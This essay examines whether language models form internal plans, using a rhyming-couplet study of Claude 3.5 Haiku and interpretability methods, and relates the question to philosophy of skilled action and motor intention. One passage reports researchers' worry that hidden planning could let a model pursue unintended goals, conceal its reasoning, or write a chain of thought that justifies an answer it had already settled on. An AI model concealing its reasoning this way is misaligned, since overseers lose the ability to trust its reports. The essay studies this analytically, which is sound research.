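# Internal plans in language models: when they explain behaviour and how they are detected

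## What a plan inside a system would be

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of its text still looks planned. For example, a line of verse ends on a rhyme, or a piece of code defines a variable that it will need ten lines later. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know whether something inside the model specified the rhyme or the later use of the variable before the model wrote it. The model had a plan if something did, and if it also influenced the words leading up to that point.

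The standard example in language models is a couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model has to supply the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that line must rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first line. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" meets both requirements.

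*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can produce such a line. The model can improvise, producing each word when it is due and selecting a rhyme (such as "rabbit" or "habit") only at the final position, or it can plan, settling on "rabbit" in advance and producing the earlier words so that the line can end there. Both methods can produce the same line, so a reader cannot tell from the line alone which one the model used.

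Behaviour can accord with a plan without being guided by one. A river may reach the sea by a route that an engineer might have drawn, but no part of the river specifies the sea. A walker who has set out for the sea will take another path to the same beach if she learns that hers is closed. A plan is a state that specifies an outcome not yet reached, or steps towards it, and helps select the earlier steps. A state that specifies the ending of a text but has no effect on the words before it is only a forecast, and a state that shapes those words without specifying any ending is more like a habit.

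### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett's essay *A Cure for the Common Code* describes a program that acts in accordance with a plan without being guided by one. The designer of a chess program had complained to Dennett about a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was a useful description, because an opponent who believed it could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But although the program had layers of explicit representation, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from other computations.

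*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) examines how this could happen, and starts by looking for the goal in the running system instead of the program. A chess program with no line about queens might still contain a rule to deploy whichever piece has the highest rating at the moment. Running that rule in the opening would construct the goal of deploying the queen, so the system would have an explicit goal after all. Similarly, a language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, correspond to the program and are the same for every poem. A plan to end this line of the couplet on "rabbit" would have to exist in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes this prompt.

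If the running system never constructs the goal, Cummins finds several places where the information could still be. It may be in the order of operations. A fault-finding program that checks capacitors only after verifying the power supply need not store the fact that the power supply works, because it would not otherwise have reached the capacitors. Similarly, a chess program might consider its low-rated pieces first, reject their moves because its scoring overvalues aggression, and so end up moving its queen much too early. The information may also be partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to his house made up of lefts, rights and counted houses. They bring a visitor to his door without stating where he lives, and nobody could work out the address without walking the route or tracing it on a map. In the same way, a chess program's clumsy tactics for controlling the centre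 might provoke good opponents into drawing out its queen. Cummins remarks that the goal is then really the opponent's.

He adds that even if the program did contain the instruction to deploy the queen early, the system running it would merely execute the rule. It would no more represent the rule than a rubber band represents the rule to stretch when pulled. The system does represent the position on the board, because it builds and stores a record of it and uses that record to compute its moves.

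A model improvising verse could reach "rabbit" in a similar way. "Carrot" and "grab" make words about hunger likely, words about hunger make animals likely, and at the last position "rabbit" is the animal that rhymes. An observer could successfully predict "rabbit" and say that the model was heading for it all along, even though no state earlier in the line represented the word. The information that led to "rabbit" would be in the prompt and in the patterns of English, much as Cummins's address is in the street map.

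### When information is explicit

Dennett later sorted these cases in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982). Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets out and defends his classification. An explicit representation is a physical item that has a meaning and is stored in the system, which can interpret and use it. An implicit representation is whatever the explicit ones logically imply: a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the system has never drawn that conclusion. Tacit representation is harder to define, and Dennett explains it with a pocket calculator. The calculator answers "4" to "2 + 2" without looking up a rule of arithmetic, because engineers built its circuits to behave as the rules require. A calculator that used a stored table of sums would give the same answers,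 but from explicit representations.

Spitzer thinks that tacit representations really are representations, since the circuitry carries information about how to add and has the function of doing so. Cummins would not count rules that a system merely executes as representations. This disagreement matters little for the couplet. A model's general ability to rhyme may well be tacit in its weights, but a planner and an improviser would both have that ability. They differ in whether some state stands for "rabbit" partway through this line.

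Some tacit competence is unavoidable. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues this for neural networks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If a chess player chose moves only by consulting an inner picture of the board, something would still have to choose the move on the inner board, and so on without end, so at some point the system has to respond without consulting a further picture. Smith's more awkward example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which searches through possible continuations before it moves. If it prefers one move because a search 200 moves deep found better positions down that branch, the preference is recorded somewhere, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Most people would call this planning, but researchers looking for one state that holds the reasons could find nothing.

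In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed judging whether stored information is explicit by how much computation the system needs to get at it. Information counts as explicit if the system can do this in constant time. He thought that ordinary intuitions about explicitness, which tend to picture it as lying on the surface like words on a page, were inconsistent. The numeral "5" gives the number five at once, whereas "the fifth root of 3125" requires calculation unless the reader has memorised the powers of five. On this account, explicitness depends on the user as well as on the code. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) looks for a middle way between this process view and a structural view, keeping a requirement on the form of the information while treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

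Kirsh's question matters in practice for interpretability because both the researcher and the rest of the network use a model's activations. Information is decodable when a researcher can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. A powerful enough decoder might recover the word "rabbit" from activations even if no later part of the network could. Whether "rabbit" can serve as a plan depends on whether the parts of the network that produce the words leading up to "rabbit" can recover it.

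A plan is *explicitly represented* when an identifiable internal state carries it and an experimenter could change that state separately from the rest of the system. A plan is *implicit in the dynamics* when the system reaches its goal in an orderly way because of how it evolves, with no separate state that specifies the outcome. Some philosophers of action believe that skill needs nothing more. A plan is *verbalised* when the model writes it in its output, for instance in a chain of thought, the working that many models produce before they answer.

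Interpretability papers often use "explicit" and "implicit" differently. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning explicit when the model outputs its planning representations, and implicit when those representations are part of its hidden activations. Its "implicit planning" therefore means an explicitly represented plan that the model has not verbalised, which is close to the opposite of a plan implicit in the system's dynamics.

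### How a language model computes the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that first cuts text into *tokens*. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The line break is important in the couplet because it is the last token the model processes before the second line begins.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of *layers*; Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26. The list at a given position after a given layer is the *hidden state* there. If x(i, l) stands for the hidden state at position i after layer l, each layer adds two things to it:

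x(i, l+1) = x(i, l) + what attention brings in from other positions + what a small local network computes at position i

*Attention* is the only step at which positions exchange information. For position i, the layer gives a weight to each position up to and including i, based on how well a query vector computed at i matches a key vector computed at the other position. It then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to their weights. It never reads from later positions, which do not exist yet when the model is generating text. The model uses the top hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next.

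This arrangement allows a plan but does not require one. Every position in the second line can attend to what the network computes at the line break, so a hidden state there could specify "rabbit", and the positions that produce "hunger" or "starving" could use it. But those positions can also attend directly to "carrot" and "grab".

It may seem odd to expect look-ahead from a network that developers have trained only to predict the next token. Yet the best guess about the next word often depends on where the sentence is going. Maar and colleagues use questions whose answer is a noun: a model about to write "an" rather than "a" does better if it already has "elephant" in hand. For the couplet, the laws of probability give

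P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(w ends the line | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, and w ends the line)

where the sum runs over every word w that could end the line. A perfect predictor of human verse would thus give the same probabilities as a machine that weighed each possible ending and asked what would lead up to it. The equation is silent on how the predictor gets its numbers. It could compute the terms on the right, or it could have learned the left-hand side directly, as the calculator gets its sums right without consulting arithmetic.

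Training can also favour early hidden states that help predict later words, even when they do little to predict the next one. It scores the model's predictions at all positions of a text and adjusts the weights to improve them together. Because the computation at later positions uses earlier hidden states, an error in predicting "rabbit" can change what the network learns to compute at the line break.

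Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this objection also applies to planning in activations, but reply that models may still manage simpler, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak. Rhyming needs little more than that, and quite simple programs wrote passable verse before large language models existed. The reply is fair, but it also means that rhymes are weak evidence about long or complicated plans.

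Researchers use several tools to look for plans in a model's activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the coming rhyme, from the activations. *Activation patching* means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run and observing the output. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations to shift the output in a particular way. A *feature* is a direction in activation space, found by a trained decomposition, that tends to represent one concept. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, while patching and steering test whether changing it changes what the model writes.

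### What turns on the answer

If the hidden state at the line break carries "rabbit" as a plan, a researcher could read off the ending before the model writes the second line. The researcher could also predict that swapping in "habit" would change the ending and probably the phrase that leads up to it. If the model improvises, there is no planned word at the line break to swap. One can still predict its behaviour, as the rival designer predicted the early queen, but the prediction depends on circumstances staying the same. Cummins imagines directions that use parked cars as landmarks. They work on most evenings because the neighbours are home, but on other evenings they lead the visitor to the wrong place.

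The answer also affects how much we can learn from a model's written reasoning. If models can hold plans in their activations, a chain of thought may omit some of the planning, and may even be a justification written for an answer the model had already settled on. Nainani and colleagues worry that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Smith's argument suggests that inspecting activations may not settle this worry. Animals pursue reproductive success very effectively without representing it anywhere, and a network could likewise pursue something that no list of its features would contain. Finding an explicitly represented plan therefore shows that the model has at least that plan, but finding none doesn't rule out that the model is pursuing a goal.

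## Objections to inner plans as the causes of skilled action

Philosophers debated whether skilled action needs an inner plan long before anyone looked for plans in neural networks. A cook, a tennis player and a canoeist all achieve goals in ways that an observer could describe as a plan, but critics of inner plans argue that the plan may exist only in the observer's description. Some critics reject only the idea that every intelligent act needs a plan behind it, while others hold that the basic skills of perceiving and acting involve no states that are about anything.

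### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, acting intelligently means doing two things: considering what one ought to do, and then doing it. A chef, for instance, would have to recite his recipe to himself before he could cook from it. The argument of Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), runs as follows:

1. An act is intelligent only if an earlier and equally intelligent act of planning steered it.
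2. Planning is itself something people do, and they do it shrewdly or stupidly.
3. Shrewd planning therefore needs an earlier act of planning how to plan, which needs another before it, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before beginning to act.

People do act intelligently, so Ryle rejects the first premise. Ryle's earlier lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) makes the same point by analogy with borrowing money. Nobody could borrow money if nobody had any. Likewise, if every act had to get its intelligence from an earlier act, no act would have any to pass on.

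Choosing and applying a plan or principle already takes intelligence. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man has to think of a suitable moral principle rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. He then has to fit it to this man and this sea, which no general principle describes. Ryle imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them on demand but still plays badly, and further maxims about how to apply them would not help him. Ryle also rejects the suggestion that a good but untaught player knows the maxims "implicitly", because someone could have all that knowledge, in whatever form, and still play stupidly. Smith's point about the player who consults an inner chessboard is similar.

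Ryle accepted that people plan. He granted that a chess player may need time to plan her moves, and that she may plan them well and play them badly. But he denied that intelligence comes from planning. A clown who trips on purpose does one clever thing, and his cleverness lies in how and when he trips. The regress argument refutes the theory that every clever step comes from a plan. It is not evidence against any particular plan, so someone who finds a plan in a poet or a machine can accept it.

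The usual reply challenges the first premise's assumption that a plan can guide an action only if the agent consults it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's 1975 example of a person who leaves a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing the door. She uses her knowledge that this opens the door without rehearsing it. If using knowledge need not be an intentional act, it needs no planning of its own, and the regress does not start.

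In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) uses a deliberately silly story to show how instructions might guide someone who never consults them. A little man in the person's head keeps a library. When the person wants to tie his shoes, the little man fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction and pushes a button that sets off levers and cogs. This alone only moves the intelligence into the little man, but Fodor then gives him subordinates. The little man telephones a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers with duties like flexing the fingers. Fodor explains that the little man is a temporary stand-in for psychological faculties that nobody could yet specify. If the jobs become simpler at each level, the series can end in mechanisms that need no intelligence. Philosophers call such mechanisms *subpersonal* because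 they are parts of a person, not things the person does.

Ryle's defenders think that this loses what he wanted to explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney accepts that practice can make rule-following automatic. But she objects that if a hidden mechanism simply happens to apply the right rule, its success is unexplained, and if it can work appropriately without intelligence, she asks why anyone needed to posit the rule. Ellen Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* that automatic mechanisms cannot both stop the regress and give the intellectualist an adequate account of skilful action. A newer form of the regress doesn't rely on intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car can be intelligent without being intentional,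 so calling the use of knowledge unintentional may not exempt it from Ryle's demand.

Tanney's question has an answer in some cases. If replacing one stored instruction with another changed how a person tied her shoes without affecting her other skills, the instruction would explain something that the rest of the machinery does not. The regress does not rule out such states, but it does show that anyone who finds one still has to explain the competence that puts it to use.

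### Dreyfus and the expert's swing

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, started from the experience of becoming skilled. His *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) follows the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty and describes five stages in learning a skill from instruction. A novice driver obeys rules, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which words cannot adequately capture. The learner comes to recognise more features than she can handle, and she becomes competent by choosing a plan that determines which ones matter. A chess player who has decided to attack the enemy king, for example, can ignore the weaknesses that the attack creates in her own position. The proficient player sees what to aim at without choosing it, but still has to calculate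 how to get there. The expert also sees how to get there. Dreyfus reports that excellent chess players can move every five to ten seconds without a serious drop in quality, which leaves little time to compare alternatives.

In Dreyfus's account of skill, beginners follow step-by-step rules and learners at the middle stage use plans. He argues that experts act without either. Experts are not aware of representing a goal and could not describe one if asked, and a system can reach an end state without containing anything that specifies it. Dreyfus concludes that experts do not need an inner representation of the goal.

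Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. A beginner makes an effort to keep her eye on the ball and her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in the game feels her arm going to the right place, with the racket at an angle she may not even notice. She senses whether she is getting closer to the best position or further from it, but she could not say what that position is. To show that this is possible, Dreyfus uses Merleau-Ponty's example of a soap bubble. The bubble starts out deformed and becomes a sphere as each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it. The final shape plays no part in causing the process. If the swing works like that, any plan in it is implicit in the dynamics.

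John Searle objected that moving one's arm differs from having an electrode move it, and that the difference is an intention at work in the movement. Dreyfus replied that the player lets the situation draw the stroke out of her but can stop whenever she wants, while someone whose arm is moved by an electrode cannot.

Dreyfus finds it harder to explain how the expert learned. To learn from success and failure, she would seem to need a goal to measure them against. Dreyfus suggests that she needs only a feeling of tension that eases as she gets nearer to the best position. But in the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher can follow such clues without knowing where the object is only because another player knows. To explain how the tension could guide her without anything already representing the goal, Dreyfus turns to Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which a rabbit's successes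 and failures shape its neural connections. In a familiar kind of situation, its brain activity then behaves like a ball on hilly ground, tending to roll to the bottom of the nearest valley. Movements follow the local slope, so nothing has to represent the lowest point.

The expert's own report cannot settle the question, because the subpersonal mechanisms in Fodor's reply would also work without her noticing. The objection therefore depends mainly on Freeman's theory, which resembles the soap bubble less than Dreyfus suggests. An undisturbed bubble always ends as a sphere, but a tennis player can return the same ball down the line or across the court, and Freeman's landscape can have more than one valley. If her brain activity settled into one valley before the swing began, and this determined where the ball would go, that state would be a plan for the stroke. Dreyfus allows that the valley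 could be called a representation in a very weak sense, because it incorporates past experience and leads to action. That weak sense may be enough for a plan, though only movement science can establish whether brains have such states.

Dreyfus also cited simulated neural networks as support, since they respond well to new inputs without retrieving any particular memory. But this evidence concerns how a skill persists between performances, and it doesn't show whether a network forms a plan while performing.

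### Plans that leave the action open

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected to how artificial intelligence researchers understood plans more than to plans themselves. Planning programs at the time typically worked out a sequence of actions and then executed it, and many cognitive scientists thought people did much the same. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argues that people cannot fully foresee the circumstances in which they will carry out a plan, so they settle the details by responding to what they encounter. She concludes that a plan is a resource for acting and cannot be a program that fixes what the person will do.

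Suchman's example is a canoeist about to run some rapids. The canoeist may plan her descent from above the falls: keep as far left as possible, go between two large rocks, then work hard to the right around the next group. Once she is in the water, she has to deal with the current from stroke to stroke. Suchman thinks she then effectively abandons the plan and relies on her skill in handling a canoe. The plan was useful because it put her in the best position to use that skill.

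Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT, built a program in a similar spirit called Pengi (1987), which played a video game in which a penguin dodges bees and kicks blocks of ice at them. Pengi chose each action from the current situation, without planning a sequence of moves, and identified things on the screen by their role in what the penguin was doing, such as the bee it was chasing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) cites Pengi as early evidence that close coupling of perception and action can produce competent behaviour without an explicit model of the world. Agre and Chapman later compared plans to directions that one person gives another and that the listener has to interpret along the way. According to Rafiee and Sutton, Chapman's work on situated planning kept plans but had the agent continually revise them based on what it perceived.

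A defender of inner plans can accept nearly all of this. The canoeist enters the rapids on the left because of what she means to do after the two rocks, and she would have entered somewhere else if she had chosen another channel. Her plan shaped her approach but left every paddle stroke to skill. Suchman's argument defeats the idea that a plan is a complete program, but it doesn't rule out plans that constrain an action and leave most of it open. An early choice of "rabbit" would likewise rule out many second lines for the carrot couplet and still leave many possible.

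Pengi, by contrast, had no plan of this kind, just as Dennett's chess program had none for its queen. But Pengi's method depended on the fact that nearly everything that mattered in the game was on the screen at the time.

### The Watt governor

Tim van Gelder offered the governor of a steam engine as a model of how a mind might work without representations. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he considers how to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed while the steam pressure and load vary. A modern engineer might write a program that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the throttle. James Watt's eighteenth-century governor keeps the speed steady without measuring or calculating anything.

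The flywheel turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle, so that rising arms reduce the supply of steam. The engine slows, the arms drop, and more steam enters. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, and ω is the speed of the engine, the arms obey

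θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here n is the gearing between flywheel and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of an arm, r measures friction at the hinge, and the dashes mark rates of change. The first term describes the effect of rotation, which swings the arms outwards, the second describes gravity, which pulls them down, and the third describes friction, which damps their motion. In a second equation, for the engine, how ω changes depends on θ, because θ sets the throttle. The two variables are therefore coupled, meaning that each appears in the equation that governs the other.

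Van Gelder argues against saying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. He holds that a representation should help to explain how the device works, and that the two equations already explain it completely. He adds that the angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily. Then, if the spindle turns fast enough to lift the arms, they settle where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), and a faster engine holds them higher. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it. Angle and speed continually influence each other, and van Gelder thinks "standing for" is too simple a description of that relation.

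William Bechtel replies in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms represents the flywheel's speed. He counts something as a representation when it stands in for something else and another part of the system uses it in that role. Watt needed the arms because the flywheel's speed cannot operate a valve directly. The arms turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. The equations do not compete with this account, because they describe how the representation changes and has its effects. Bechtel does not see the lag as a problem either, since a representation can be inaccurate.

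Bechtel seems to be right that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. An engineer repairing a governor that ran too fast would want to know whether the angle still tracked the speed, and she could not learn from the equations alone that this is what the arms are for. But the arms do not give the governor a plan, because their angle represents the engine's current speed (or its speed a moment ago), not its target speed. The target speed depends on the lengths and weights of the parts, which stay the same as the engine runs. In Cummins's terms, they belong with the program, and the running system never constructs the goal. A device can therefore use representations and reach its goal reliably while its only plan is implicit in its dynamics.

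### Coupling without content

Enactivists treat cognition as an agent's skilled engagement with its surroundings, and they base their explanations on that engagement instead of on an inner model of the world. A fielder's fingers move up or down to meet a fast ball before he can decide where to put them. Mark Rowlands, who shares much of the enactivist outlook, counts such movements as representational because they carry information about the ball, have the function of tracking it and can misrepresent it. Andy Clark and Rick Grush place the representation in brain circuits that anticipate the body's next position during a movement. Gallagher (2015) disagrees with all three in *Re-presenting representations*.

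Gallagher argues that a representation must be *decoupleable*, or able to stand in for something absent, as a memory can. The processes that guide a catch depend from moment to moment on sight of the ball and feedback from the body. Without these, the processes would no longer be part of the catch, so he concludes that they are not representations. Clark and Grush concede that their anticipating circuits are not fully decoupleable. Gallagher also thinks that the word "representation" adds nothing to the explanation. Once a theorist has described how ball, eye and hand affect one another in enough detail to justify calling some part of this a representation, the description already explains the catch. A review of Rowlands's book *Body Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews includes the joke that the concept contributes less than the effort needed to justify using the term.

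Rowlands replies that a movement is decoupled enough if it can misrepresent, as when the fingers point up for a ball that arrives low. Gallagher answers that people make no mistake when they imagine an action they should not and will not perform. He is right that representing something absent is different from representing something wrongly. But full decoupling is a strange requirement for a plan in use. A navigator who corrects her course at every landmark depends on what she sees, and she is still heading for a particular port. Clark and Grush also accept that one can describe their circuits as a small dynamical system, but they think the question is which description is more useful.

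The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay tries to show how much the surroundings can guide action, using the example of a ride from Aix to Ghent. The rider might remember directions or follow road signs. If he has made the trip many times, he can also decide on Ghent, set off and let the familiar roads and landscape guide him and his horse, without needing a representation of the route. But if the road forks and the other branch goes to Bruges, where he also often rides, the landscape cannot determine which branch he takes, because it is the same whichever town he is bound for. His choice of branch must depend on something that has lasted since he decided on Ghent.

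Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin press a more sweeping objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Their target is *content*, the property that a belief or a map has when it presents the world as being a certain way. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. The information that natural science finds in brains is covariation: one thing varies reliably with another, as the rings in a trunk vary with the age of the tree.
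3. Covariation does not make anything true or false. A trunk with a ring missing is unusual, but it is not mistaken.
4. A state of the brain therefore does not acquire content by covarying with something in the world.

Hutto and Myin find no other natural source of content for what they call basic minds, which perceive and act without language, so they conclude that these minds have no content. But they accept that people who have mastered a language and its shared practices have thoughts with content.

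The main reply appeals to function, and Ruth Millikan has developed it furthest. If evolution or learning has given a state the job of tracking the ball, the state can fail at that job. The possibility of failure provides a standard of correctness, which covariation alone does not. Hutto and Myin accept that states have such functions and that an animal's responses can aim at food or a mate, but they deny that aiming at something is the same as representing it as being a certain way. On their view, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has failed to get food but has not made a false judgment. Philosophers still dispute whether function plus use is enough for content, and some criteria are meant to answer the objection for artificial networks.

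Hutto and Myin's claim is radical. Gallagher's discussion of catching supports a more moderate claim, that much skilled action involves no representation of its outcome and that theorists should not assume one. Evidence affects the two claims differently. Suppose a researcher finds a state in a migrating bird's brain and, by altering it, sends the bird to a different wintering ground. A moderate should accept that a plan guided this flight, while Hutto and Myin could accept the state and its effects but still deny that it had any content.

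### Acting on what is absent

*Doing without Representing?* (1994), by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, accepts that some systems work with little or no inner representation, but objects that the critics have picked favourable examples. The governor is in constant physical contact with the engine whose speed it controls, and a reactive robot can keep sensing the wall it has to avoid. Other problems, which Clark and Toribio call *representation-hungry*, require an agent to deal with things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or to respond alike to things that have little physically in common, such as all the valuable objects in a room.

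The argument from absence starts from the fact that something absent cannot affect the agent now. If the agent still behaves in a way that suits it, something present must be standing in for it, and the obvious candidate is a state of the agent. This does not make all planning representation-hungry. A tennis player returning a ball can see the ball, the court and her opponent. But if she plays to the backhand to open up the court for the stroke after next, she is acting on a position that does not yet exist. The canoeist can see the rocks from above the falls, but she is choosing between descents and will make only one of them. The argument applies most clearly to Gallagher's example of imagining an action that one will never perform.

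One enactivist answer is that absence is a matter of degree. A road sign or a worn path can connect a traveller with a town that is out of sight, so a theorist should look for such traces before assuming that the traveller represents the town internally. Gallagher goes further and proposes to treat deliberation and problem-solving as dynamic engagement, continuous with catching a ball. This is more a research programme than an explanation. It would have to show what keeps the rider on course for Ghent at the fork, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay leaves open whether imagining and remembering need representation. Hutto and Myin can allow content in the rider's case because he uses language, but they would have to explain the migrating bird by some lasting inner state without content. Both sides would then accept that the state guides the flight, and they would disagree about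 what content requires.

The carrot couplet is less representation-hungry than it first appears. The word "rabbit" is absent when the second line begins, but "carrot" and "grab it" are already there. An enactivist could say that these words guide the model as the landscape guides the rider, and that the model responds to them afresh at each step. This explanation is harder to defend if changing an internal state at the line break, while keeping the words on the page the same, changes both the line's ending and the words leading up to it.

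## Whether bodily movement is guided by motor plans

Defenders of inner plans rarely claim that a plan settles every movement in advance. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treated intentions as partial plans. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014) gives the example of a person who intends to cross seven bridges in 48 hours and decides later which bridges to cross and when. Her intention is stable, so she does not keep reconsidering it, and it limits what else she can sensibly choose. Bratman also required a person's intentions to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, as Brozzo explains in *Motor Intentions* (2017). For example, someone who believes that a journey takes at least half an hour would be irrational to intend to make it in fifteen minutes.

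Plans of this kind do not specify how a hand closes on a cup. Elisabeth Pacherie designed a model with three levels of intention to fill this gap, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie's *Intentions* (2019) updates it. A *distal intention* concerns a goal that may be far off, such as attending a conference, and leads to further intentions about travel and accommodation. A *proximal intention* ties the plan to what the person can now perceive, such as a particular door and its handle. A *motor intention* specifies the movement in detail and corrects it, mostly without the person noticing. All three levels help to control the action as it unfolds, whereas in Bratman's account an intention about the future gives way to one about the present when the time comes to act.

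Pacherie added the motor level partly because an intention can cause the right movement in the wrong way. John intends to get down on his knees and propose, but he is so overcome with emotion that he feels weak and sinks to the floor. His intention caused the movement, but he did not perform it as an action. Pacherie argues that this is because the causal chain contained no motor intention. Chen's *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (2025) changes the story so that a cramp brings John down while his motor representation of kneeling remains perfectly normal. If this is possible, a correct and detailed plan can accompany a movement that something else caused, so finding a plan that matches a movement is not enough to explain the movement.

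### Outcomes in the motor system

Motor intentions involve what neuroscientists call *motor representations*, states that are thought to specify the outcome of a small-scale bodily action, such as grasping, and to guide the movement. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that some of these states specify outcomes, not only joint angles and muscle contractions. They describe two tests, in which researchers either vary the movement while keeping the outcome the same or vary the outcome while keeping the movement the same.

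The first test can be done with ordinary pliers, which a person closes her hand to use for grasping, and reverse pliers, which require her to open it. Neural activity that accompanies grasping with both tools cannot just be tracking the closing of the fingers. The second test compares the same grasping movement when the object will be eaten and when it will be put somewhere, or with and without an object to grasp. In experiments of both kinds, some markers of motor processing depended on the outcome. Brozzo also describes recordings that Rizzolatti and colleagues made in 1988 from single neurons in the premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements. Some neurons fired only for one type of grip, others for any grasp with the hand, and others for a grasp with either the hand or the mouth.

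Butterfill and Sinigaglia accept that information about an outcome only counts as a representation of it if the information also guides processing, and they give two reasons to believe that it does. First, the best way to grasp a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is about to carry its contents or empty it, so the motor system would plan more easily if it represented outcomes. Second, the motor system has to predict the effects of a movement in order to correct it, and predicting them joint by joint would be laborious because the hand alone can move in over 20 independent ways. These reasons show that representing outcomes would be useful, and the recordings show that outcomes can be decoded from motor activity. Together they make a good case, but neither shows what happens when someone changes the state that carries the outcome.

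Butterfill and Sinigaglia also argue that motor representations differ from intentions in format, much as a line on a map differs from written directions for the same route. Imagining a movement "from the inside" takes about as long as making it, and an awkwardly turned cup handle makes both harder. People who judge whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand are less accurate when the position would be hard for a real hand to reach. This effect doesn't occur with rotated letters. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do equally well with hands and letters. Intentions don't have these bodily limits. Anyone can think about grasping an object far out of reach, and no posture could express the intention to cross seven bridges.

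### How intentions and movements come to agree

This difference in format creates what Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the *interface problem*, which is to explain how intentions and motor representations come to match. Suppose there is a lever on your right and a button on your left, and you decide to pull the lever. Your motor system must then represent reaching for the lever, and its match with your intention should not be a matter of luck. Seeing the lever cannot explain the match, because you saw the button too. The intention might cause a motor representation with the same content, but this seems to require a translation between formats, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that nothing is known about how such a translation would work.

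Their own answer avoids translation. A person can point at a map and say "Follow this route!" without describing the route. Similarly, an intention to "do *that*" could pick out an action by deferring to a motor representation of it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the person has to know which line on the map to point at, and that deferral doesn't explain how they know. They propose an intermediate level of *motor schemas*, which are stored outlines of types of action with some values left open. A schema for reaching might leave attention and perception to fill in the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow. By practising an action, a person acquires both the schema and a concept linked to it. A skating fan can think about a triple salchow, but only someone able to perform the jump has the concept that can activate the schema.

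Shepherd's *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (2017) replies that the link between concept and schema is what needed explaining. He suggests that some intentions have contents in both formats. His evidence comes from experiments in which people move a hidden hand towards a target on a screen while the cursor moves at an angle, typically 45 degrees, to the hand's true direction. When Mazzoni and Krakauer told participants about the rotation and gave them neighbouring targets to aim at, they corrected for it immediately. Although they had been hitting the target, they then began to drift away from where they were aiming, because the motor system was still reducing the mismatch between the expected and observed movement of the cursor. Taylor and Ivry ran 320 trials instead of 80, and by the end their participants had almost eliminated the error, some by deliberately changing their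 aim.

Day and colleagues asked participants to report where they were aiming before each movement. The automatic learning was strongest around the place each person aimed at most often, and weakened with distance from it. Shepherd concludes that the conscious aim reaches the motor system in a form it can use directly. Mylopoulos and Pacherie think the results may show only that intentions and motor representations are closely coordinated, and this seems right. The experiments do not settle what form the aim takes, but they do show that a consciously chosen aim affects what the motor system learns.

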